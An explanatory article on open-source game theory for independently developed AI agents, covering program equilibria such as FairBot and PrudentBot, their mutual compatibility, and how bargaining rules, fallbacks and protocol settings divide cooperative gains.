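# Choosing and standardizing cooperation protocols for independently developed AI systems

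## Programs that read each other, and why cooperation has many designs

Software already trades shares and bids for advertising space, and AI systems are taking over more of the decisions that people and companies used to make. A system's principal is the person or organization it acts for. Two principals can often both gain if their systems cooperate, but each would gain a little more by cheating, so each system needs a cooperation scheme, which is a method for deciding whether, and on what terms, to cooperate with the other.

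A program can read another program's code before it acts, an option people don't have with each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such encounters open-source game theory. Its best-known result is that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in situations where players without that access would not. Many schemes achieve this, but some of them fail to cooperate with one another, so developers who work separately have to choose compatible schemes.

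### The program game

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either takes 1 for itself (defects) or gives 3 to the other (cooperates), and each cares only about its own total. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting adds 1 to a player's own total whatever the other does. Two players who simply pick actions will therefore both defect and get 1 each. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3, but it is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by defecting.

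In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's code as input, and the two programs then output the actions that determine the payoffs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named the central concept. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among programs rather than actions, meaning a pair of submitted programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. The programs must stop and produce an answer. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a language without loops, and later work often treats a program that runs forever as if it had defected.

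Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full code transparency a strong assumption because real access is usually partial. One system may be able to query another without seeing its internal parameters, or may know only which company built it. Even having the code may not help much. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 in which every program received its opponent's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. Glass adds that in practice one agent learns another's strategy by investigating it.

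The model does fit some cases almost literally. In an interview with Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the program-equilibrium researcher Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a charity that publishes the code of the system managing its donations. Owners of trading programs, by contrast, have an incentive to keep their code secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss.

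### Four programs that cooperate

The oldest solution is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. Two copies of the same CliqueBot cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player swaps its copy for any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Researchers found this program several times. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and calls it Cooperate with Copies.

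FairBot, unlike CliqueBot, bases its choice on what the other program would do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and his co-authors call the same design DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent can therefore earn at most 3 against FairBot, and only by cooperating.

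FairBot cooperates with its own copy, though this result is much less obvious. Each program waits for a proof about the other and neither has a rule for going first, so it looks as though both searches must run out and both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, got this wrong at first.

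The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. Here, P is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever a proof of P exists, so the system can prove from the code that "if P has a proof, then P is true". P therefore has a proof, the search finds it, and both programs cooperate.

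The theorem holds in this case because logicians can construct a sentence S that reads "if S has a proof, then the two FairBots cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both S and that S has a proof. Together, these give a proof that the FairBots cooperate. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate. This reasoning shows that if S has a proof, the FairBots cooperate, which is what S states. The reasoning is therefore a proof of S, so S has a proof and the FairBots cooperate.

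The two programs don't need to share any code. Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates with the first." A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first one cooperate, so a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true. Löb's theorem then applies to "A and B" as before.

Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch's version looks only at proofs of up to k characters. For large enough k the copies still cooperate, but for very small k they find no proof and defect. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a computer proof checker. Oesterheld pointed out in the interview that nothing in the argument depends on cooperation being the good outcome. A program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect therefore finds that proof when it faces its own copy, and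 defects.

A larger practical difficulty is that proofs need a program one can reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) warns that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. Running the opponent is easier, but the naive version, "run the other program against me and copy what it does", fails because two such programs call each other without end.

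*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixed this with a random element. An ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so it eventually ends. The chain takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

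The probability ε cannot be too large, because outright cooperation is a gift to a cheat. Suppose the other player submits a program that always defects. With probability ε it meets outright cooperation and collects 4. The rest of the time the ε-grounded FairBot simulates it, sees a defection and defects, which leaves the cheat with 1. Its expected payoff is

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

A cooperating program gets 3, while one that always defects can expect 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 at ε = 0.05. Cheating therefore gains nothing as long as ε ≤ 2/3. Defecting only some of the time does no better, because each percentage point of extra cooperation loses a player 0.01 but returns 0.03(1 − ε), which is a net gain whenever ε is below 2/3.

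Both kinds of FairBot cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns them 3 where defecting would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot searches for two proofs, one that the opponent cooperates with it and one that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, and cooperates only if it finds both. It can't find the second proof for an unconditional cooperator, so it defects.

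Proving that a proof-searching opponent defects against a defector requires proving that the opponent's search finds no proof. This cannot be done in ordinary arithmetic without the added assumption that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot's second search therefore includes that assumption, without which PrudentBot would not cooperate with a copy of itself.

It is not clear that a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. In the same interview, Oesterheld raised the possibility that the opponent's author picked a program at random from a set. The set might contain an unconditional cooperator and a second program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the first then loses the cooperation of the second. But PrudentBot's rule looks better for a program that mostly meets opponents nobody designed strategically.

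The table shows what each of the four earns, assuming that the proof searches are long enough.

| Program | Against its own copy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 − ε |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |

### Why equilibrium does not settle the choice

All four programs are in equilibrium with their own copies, and so are others. Game theorists call a result a "folk theorem" if it shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. The economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each proved one for program games. They showed that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can secure 1 by defecting,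 so programs can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least 1.

Tennenholtz's proof shows how to write the programs. A designer picks an outcome and writes a program that contains each player's part in it and the harshest punishment available against each player. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its part, and if one player has submitted something else, it punishes that player. A player that deviates then gets no more than it could have secured alone, so it gains nothing by deviating.

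The range of outcomes is uncomfortably wide. Oesterheld told Filan that "almost everything can happen". Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. So is an arrangement in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, with payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively.

Equilibrium theory thus leaves open both which outcome a developer should aim for and which program to use. Even if everybody agrees on 3 for each, many different programs produce that outcome when paired with their own copies. A program in equilibrium is a good reply to a particular partner's program, so a developer who does not know the partner's program cannot choose on that basis.

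### Two developers, two CliqueBots

Suppose two developers both choose CliqueBot. One writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect". The other writes "if the two programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The logic is the same, and both developers hope for mutual cooperation. But the texts differ, so the equality check fails and both programs defect.

| | First wording | Second wording |
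|---|---|---|
| First wording | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Second wording | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each wording is in equilibrium with its own copy, but two programs with different wordings earn only 1 each, the same as if neither could read the other. One developer could fix this by switching to the other's wording, but if both switch at the same time, the wordings still differ. If each developer picked blindly among n equally natural wordings, they would match with probability 1/n and earn 1 + 2/n each on average, or 1.2 with ten wordings.

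Much smaller differences, such as an extra space or a changed comment, also cause the failure by breaking the match. So does a different programming language, a problem Tennenholtz's model avoids only by assuming that the players have agreed on a language. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Spacing does not affect FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot, because they respond to what a program does, and Oesterheld has proved that several such designs also cooperate with one another. CliqueBot is the extreme case, but it shows that even developers with good intentions and sound code need to coordinate before their programs meet.

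Each of the two wordings is a cooperation scheme. If every developer writes the first one because each expects the others to, it is a convention, even if nobody announced it. If someone publishes the exact text as a specification and several developers adopt it, it is a cooperation standard. Developers might instead leave the wording open and agree on a meta-protocol, a procedure for choosing which scheme to use. For example, both systems could list the wordings they support and use the alphabetically first one on both lists. That works only if both systems follow the same procedure, so a meta-protocol needs a convention or standard of its own.

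## Testing whether two designs already cooperate

Developers need a shared standard only if their separate designs would fail to cooperate, so they should test for this first. CliqueBots with different wordings fail to cooperate with each other, but many other designs cooperate even though they work quite differently.

### Four designs that are compatible

In 2022 Oesterheld proved that four designs all cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma: FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot, a modified PrudentBot and CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues designed CIMCIC, which is short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It cooperates if it finds a proof of that implication and defects otherwise. FairBot has to prove a stronger statement, that the opponent will cooperate. An opponent that defects still can't exploit CIMCIC, because CIMCIC cooperates only when it has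 proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's.

Oesterheld modified PrudentBot because the original rejects every ε-grounded FairBot, along with any other program that might cooperate with an unconditional defector. The modified version only requires proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, which the developer sets.

The theorem covers any ε above 0 and up to 2/3, and any θ up to 1 − ε. Within those limits, any two programs drawn from the four designs cooperate. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 3 against any of the four. The table below shows what the program in each row earns with ε = 0.05 and proofs of any length allowed. It adds CliqueBot and the original PrudentBot (θ = 1) for comparison.

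| | CliqueBot | FairBot or CIMCIC | PrudentBot, θ = 0.9 | PrudentBot, θ = 1 | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| FairBot or CIMCIC | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot, θ = 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot, θ = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.15 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

CliqueBot fails to cooperate with all the others because none of them is a copy of it. The original PrudentBot fails only with ε-grounded FairBot. At ε = 0.05, ε-grounded FairBot defects against an unconditional defector 95% of the time, so a PrudentBot with any θ above 0.95 rejects it.

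PrudentBot's developer loses little from a lower θ. PrudentBot still requires proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, so defectors cannot exploit it. It only gives up the chance to exploit programs that occasionally cooperate with defectors.

### Why FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate

FairBot searches for proofs and ε-grounded FairBot runs simulations, so it is not obvious that they would cooperate. Let F stand for "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and G for "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Oesterheld's proof is as follows.

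1. If G has a proof, F is true. FairBot searches for a proof of G and cooperates when it finds one.
2. If F is true, G is true. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or runs FairBot and copies its move, which by F is to cooperate.
3. If G has a proof, G is true. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. G has a proof. The proof system can derive line 3 from the code of the two programs, and Löb's theorem turns "if G has a proof, G is true" into a proof of G.
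5. F is true, because FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates.
6. G is true, by line 2, so both programs cooperate.

The proof system applies to fixed programs, so Oesterheld treats the random choice as an extra input, a string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. A proof can then cover the two cases separately, and in line 2 both end in cooperation.

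Proving that CIMCIC cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot is simpler because it doesn't require Löb's theorem. Line 2 still holds with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, and becomes "if CIMCIC cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". This is the statement CIMCIC has to prove, so it cooperates.

### Twelve programs in Lean

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a larger set of outcomes, covering every pairing of twelve programs, including each program with a copy of itself. All the proof searches have the same length limit k, and the outcomes hold once k is large enough. AI models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of proof, but Lean checks every step, so readers mainly need to read ten definitions to trust the results. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a similar Lean library with nine programs.

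The table below lists the twelve programs and some of their outcomes. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the row program's move comes first.

| Program | When it cooperates | Own copy | FairBot | CIMCIC | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| DefectBot | Never | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| TitForTatBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | CC | CC | CC | CC |
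| DBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot | DD | open | open | CC |
| OBot | The opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| EBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent | CC | open | open | CC |
| FairBot | It proves that the opponent cooperates | CC | CC | CC | DC |
| CIMCIC | It proves that its cooperation implies the opponent's | CC | CC | CC | open |
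| CupodBot | It finds no proof that the opponent defects | DD | CD | open | DD |
| DIMDID | It finds no proof that its defection implies the opponent's | DD | open | CD | DD |
| CupodTrollBot | It finds no proof that the opponent is CupodBot | CC | open | open | DD |
| DupocTrollBot | It finds no proof that the opponent is FairBot | CC | DD | open | CC |

Of the 78 pairs, both programs cooperate in 32, both defect in 19, and one exploits the other in 18. The remaining 9 are open. These results show that compatibility depends on the particular designs, and that being able to read an opponent's code does not guarantee it. They don't estimate how often real systems would cooperate, because the library includes programs that nobody would deploy.

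### FairBot exploits CupodBot

CupodBot is short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Unlike FairBot, it cooperates when it cannot prove what its opponent will do. It never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. Even so, it defects against its own copy, and FairBot exploits it.

Critch and colleagues had conjectured the result against FairBot but could not prove it. The two programs are mirror images, with cooperation and defection swapped, but this was not quite enough to show that they make opposite moves, because the proof system they used was not symmetric under the same swap.

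Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system that treats cooperation and defection symmetrically. It has a symbol for each action, and its rules make one symbol equal 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. So swapping cooperation and defection in both programs' code also swaps both programs' moves.

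The swap turns each program into the other, so FairBot and CupodBot still face each other. In this match, one program must cooperate and the other must defect. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and earns 4, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. The result holds for every k in this proof system.

FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and finds none even though CupodBot does cooperate. CupodBot cooperates only when its own search fails, and a proof that a search fails can be longer than the search's limit. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proven statement would be false, so it defects. If there were a proof within the limit that the search fails, it would lead to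 a short proof that the program defects, which the search would have found.

The same difficulty explains the nine open pairs. For instance, CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot because it finds no proof that FairBot is CupodBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to k symbols fails. Whether that proof fits within k symbols depends on how long a proof must be to show that the system contains no contradiction of a given length, which is an unsolved problem in logic. If the proof fits, both programs cooperate; otherwise, FairBot exploits CupodTrollBot.

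PrudentBot has this problem too, which limits how far Oesterheld's theorem applies in practice. In the theorem, PrudentBot can run its second search in a stronger proof system, with no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues tested a version whose two searches both have the limit k. It cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC or its own copy only if the necessary proofs fit within the limit. Otherwise, both programs defect. Duclaux and colleagues note that once proofs have a length limit, the only substitute for the stronger system is a larger limit. FairBot and CIMCIC don't need that larger limit when they face each other or their own copies.

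### Building a table for one's own candidates

A developer can build the same kind of table for a handful of candidate programs. Each parameter setting needs its own row, since PrudentBot behaves differently at θ = 0.9 than at θ = 1. The table should also pair each program with an exact copy of itself, a reworded copy, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The test against the reworded copy identifies programs that, like CliqueBot, depend on exact text.

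Intuition is a poor way to fill in the cells, as the program DIMCID shows. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone once k is large enough, although Critch and colleagues, who gave it as an easy exercise, had answered that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. The statement DIMCID searches for is equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects", so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove that statement, and DIMCID would then defect. This means that "DIMCID defects" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable.

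Barasz and colleagues wrote software that works out the outcome for many proof-based programs, assuming proofs can be of any length. A person can work out simple cases by hand, by finding the programs' moves at level 0, then level 1, and so on. At each level, "X has a proof" counts as true if X held at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every such claim counts as true there. The moves eventually stop changing, and those final moves are the outcome.

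Take FairBot against CupodBot:

- At level 0, both programs count as having found their proofs, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects.
- At level 1, CupodBot's defection at level 0 rules out a proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects. FairBot's cooperation at level 0 rules out a proof that it defects, so CupodBot cooperates.
- At every later level, the moves at level 0 still rule out both proofs, so FairBot keeps defecting and CupodBot keeps cooperating.

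This agrees with the Lean result.

If the programs are too opaque for proofs, a developer can run each pair many times instead. These tests are weaker evidence than proofs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if one side sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can behave differently on every other input without being detected.

Once the table is complete, the developer can look for a group of programs in which each one cooperates with every other and with its own copy. Developers who choose from that group don't need to agree on one design. In the payoff table above, FairBot, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot at θ = 0.9 form such a group. The developer should count an open cell as a failure until somebody settles it, and should also check whether each program ever cooperates while its opponent defects, because a cheat could exploit that.

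A table of pairs covers only two-player games. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when three ε-grounded FairBots each simulate the other two, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. One of their solutions gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The developers would then have to agree on a source for that sequence, even though any two of their programs cooperate without a shared sequence.

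### Games with more than one good outcome

Oesterheld's theorem also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation is the only pair of moves that gives both players more than mutual defection does. All four designs aim for it, so each only has to verify that the other program will cooperate.

Many games have several good outcomes. Suppose two companies' systems can carry out a joint project under plan A, which gives the first company a payoff of 4 and the second 2, or under plan B, which gives them 2 and 4. If the systems don't settle on the same plan, each company gets 1. A version of FairBot for this game needs a target plan, such as "follow plan A if I can prove that the other program follows plan A, and otherwise walk away". Two copies of this program will both follow plan A. But if the second company writes the same program with plan B as the target, neither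 program can find the proof it needs, because neither follows the other's plan. Both programs walk away and each company gets 1, even though the programs can read each other's code and are designed to cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues listed this as an open problem. They noted that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any such game into a coordination or bargaining problem but offer no way to solve it.

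Changing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma can make mutual cooperation the wrong target. If a lone defector earned 10 instead of 4, two PrudentBots would still be in equilibrium at 3 each, but the players could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who defects alone. Mennen studied a game of this kind in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017). Proof-based programs can coordinate on who defects, but Mennen proved that no equilibrium in that game is efficient if the programs' complexity has a fixed limit.

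## How the choice of scheme divides the gains

Two schemes can both produce cooperation but divide the gains very differently. In the joint project with plans A and B, each company earns twice as much under one plan as under the other. A table of compatible designs doesn't show this difference, because both plans appear in it as successes.

### Pure coordination and bargaining problems

An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. Many games have several efficient equilibria. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sorts these games by how far the players' interests conflict.

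In a pure coordination problem, the players don't mind which efficient equilibrium they reach. For example, the two CliqueBot wordings give the same payoffs, so neither developer has a reason to hold out for its own wording.

In a bargaining problem, the players prefer different efficient equilibria. The problem is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the reversed pair. The joint project is symmetric because plan A gives the two companies 4 and 2, and plan B gives them 2 and 4. If both systems can see the same coin toss, they can follow plan A on heads and plan B on tails, which gives each company 3 on average.

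In an asymmetric bargaining problem, swapping the two parties' payoffs does not always give another possible outcome. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two developers each adopt scheme B or scheme S. The letters come from Bach or Stravinsky, a standard game in which two friends want to attend a concert together but disagree about which composer to hear.

| | Second developer adopts B | Second developer adopts S |
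|---|---|---|
| First developer adopts B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First developer adopts S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers want to use the same scheme, but the first prefers B and the second prefers S. Each can also defend its choice on principle, since B gives the larger total gain and S gives equal shares.

Some asymmetric problems leave no room for reasonable disagreement. If one equilibrium gave the first player 15 and the second player 10, while the other gave them 1 and 11, the second player would prefer the 1, 11 outcome. But that outcome has a smaller total, a wider gap and a much worse result for the player who gets less, and Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial rule would choose it.

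### Four rules and three answers

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among efficient outcomes. Most measure each player's gain over the disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to agree. In the B/S example, that is 0 for each player.

Suppose the developers can also use a shared random draw that selects B with probability p and S otherwise. The first developer then expects 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and the second expects p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The rules choose as follows:

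- The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the payoffs, which is 4 + p. This is largest at p = 1, so the rule picks B.
- The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller of the two gains. The second developer never gets more than the first, so the rule maximizes 2 − p. This is largest at p = 0, so the rule picks S.
- The Nash rule maximizes the product of the gains, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². This is largest at p = 1/2, so the rule picks a fair coin between B and S.
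- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. The first developer could gain at most 4 and the second at most 2, so the rule sets (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2. This also gives p = 1/2.

Choosing between the schemes with a fair coin gives the first developer an expected gain of 3 and the second 1.5. Without a shared coin, the last two rules result in a tie, because the product of the gains is 4 under both schemes, and each scheme gives one developer its maximum gain and gives the other developer half of its maximum. Risk dominance, which favours the safer equilibrium, also results in a tie.

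Two well-meaning developers can therefore fail to cooperate. If one aims for the largest total and the other for the most equal split, the first adopts B, the second adopts S, and both get 0. Stastny and colleagues found this failure in agents that learned by trial and error to play a repeated version of the B/S game and a grid game with a similar conflict. Agents trained separately under the same rule did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair. Agents trained under different rules did much worse, although agents able to switch rules recovered much of the loss.

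Side payments would ease the conflict. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars. If the developers adopt B and the first pays the second $0.75, they end up with $3.25 and $1.75, so both do better than with the coin. But they have to bargain over the size of the payment, and somebody has to make sure the first developer pays.

### What each rule takes for granted

Theorists compare such rules by their axioms, which are general properties a fair rule might have. The table applies to cases where the players can use lotteries.

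| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is efficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping the players' names changes nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the units of one player's payoffs changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing an option that the rule did not choose changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A player never loses because its own payoffs rose | No | Yes | No | Yes |

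John Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one with all of the first four properties. The B/S example shows the disadvantage of giving up one of the last three properties in the table, even though each seems harmless.

Units matter because payoffs to different parties may not be comparable. Halving the first developer's numbers makes the problem symmetric, with B/S payoffs of 2, 1 and 1, 2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules ignore units, so they pick a fair coin both before and after the change. The egalitarian rule, however, moves from S to the coin, and the utilitarian rule no longer prefers either scheme. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a split at the core of bargaining theory between those who treat payoffs as numbers with no meaning across people and those who treat them as something concrete, such as willingness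 to pay.

Suppose the developers exclude B on its own and keep only S, the fair coin and mixtures of the two. The Nash rule still selects the coin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives payoffs of about 2.57 and 1.71, because the first developer's highest possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3. Under this rule, a developer can gain by keeping an extreme proposal on the list even if nobody expects to adopt it.

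A different weakness of the Nash rule is that it can discourage a developer from improving its software. If the first developer improves its software and so gets 2.4 from S instead of 2, the rule selects B only a quarter of the time, and that developer's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.8. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, its expected payoff would rise to about 3.11.

Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a stronger property, that nobody loses when any payoff rises. This is false in the B/S example. If the first developer's payoff from B were 6 instead of 4, the second developer's expected payoff would fall from 1.5 to about 1.43.

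### Technical settings that move the split

Engineers who write a protocol may never discuss welfare rules, but several ordinary settings have the same effect as choosing one. One is the default for when the systems' schemes don't match, such as stopping, handing over to people, or falling back on an older interface. This default is the disagreement point. The next table shows the expected payoffs in the B/S example when one developer has a fallback worth 1.

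| Fallback payoffs | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 2.67, 1.67 | 3.5, 1.25 | 3.14, 1.43 |
| 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.67, 1.67 |

If the second developer has a fallback worth 1, the Nash rule selects S instead of the coin flip. This raises the second developer's payoff from 1.5 to 2, even though neither side uses the fallback.

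The division also depends on how the systems report what each outcome is worth to them. If the second developer triples its numbers, the utilitarian rule switches from B to S. Under the egalitarian rule, a developer can gain by understating instead. If the first developer halves its numbers, the choice moves from S to the coin, which is really worth 3 to it. Changes of scale don't affect the Nash rule's choice, but other false reports can. For example, if the second developer claims that B is worth nothing to it, the Nash rule picks S.

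The order of moves matters most when one side can commit. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that whoever commits first gets its preferred outcome, since the follower does better by matching than by refusing. If the first developer ships B and cannot change it, the second developer does best by also shipping B, for a payoff of 1. If the second developer commits to S before the first developer has chosen, the first developer does best by matching S and receives 2. Influence in a standards body could give a developer the same advantage as committing first.

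When two agents exchange offers, going first seems to matter less. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When the same model played both sides, buyers got 54.1% of the gains if they proposed first and 52.8% if they proposed second.

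The same agents were much more sensitive to losses from delay. In most of the negotiations, each extra round multiplied an agent's payoff by a discount factor, and the prompts gave both agents both factors. Buyers got 71% of the gains when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40% when the factors were reversed. Game theory predicts a much larger difference, with buyers getting 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. Even so, a protocol with a deadline or a fee per round is likely to favour whichever side loses less by waiting.

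Speed matters more in a market with many sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants choose among proposals from competing businesses. Every model tested chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. A protocol that delivers proposals one by one therefore rewards fast replies, while one that collects them and shows them together might not.

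The message format can also change how the gains are divided. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, imagine two parties choosing a format for their negotiating agents. The first has a powerful model and prefers free-form language. The second has a weaker open-source model, pays more to process text, and prefers a fixed structure. If both use free-form language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the fixed structure, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. Each loses 2 if their formats don't match. Liang and Xu tested the effect of format by allowing only numerical offers. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, this raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%. The split shifted towards sellers with two Gemini models, and five of the nine models tested showed no detectable change.

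Computing costs can make the gains unequal even when the scheme treats both sides alike. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 runs 19 simulations on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation gives each player 2 more than mutual defection does. A developer that pays 0.01 per simulation spends 0.19 of that gain, but one that pays 0.1 spends 1.9. Setting ε to 0.5 would cut the average to one simulation, but the program would then cooperate half the time with an opponent that always defects. A developer with expensive computing would therefore prefer a higher ε than one that expects many opponents to defect.

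### One scheme for all of a developer's users

The B/S payoffs are for developers, but each developer's systems act for many principals, and the same scheme applies to all of them. Suppose the first developer's payoff is the average over 100 users. Scheme B might give 80 users 5 each and the other 20 nothing, for an average of 4, while S gives every user 2. The developer would choose B, leaving 20 of its users worse off than under S.

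Existing models divide gains between their users in ways that nobody seems to have chosen. When Liang and Xu had the same model represent both buyer and seller, buyers kept an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, including 91% with the largest Qwen model. The experiment doesn't show what in the training caused these differences, and the exact shares depend on the prompts and model versions. But the three companies stayed in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers.

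If the buyer and the seller both use the same company's model, a tilt towards buyers moves money from some of that company's customers to others. The company itself may neither gain nor lose overall, so it may have little reason to notice or correct the tilt. Its interests can also differ from those of buyers and sellers alike. A company that charges by the amount of text processed earns more from a long negotiation, while the delay hurts its users. Negotiations in the main experiment took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

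Principals can influence their share of the gains through the instructions they give their agents. Liang and Xu varied how patient an agent was told to be, while holding the principal's true discount factor at 0.9. On average, buyers using five of the nine models did better by understating their patience, whereas sellers did best with the true figure for all nine. Each comparison holds the other side's instructions fixed, so the results don't show what happens when both principals adjust theirs.

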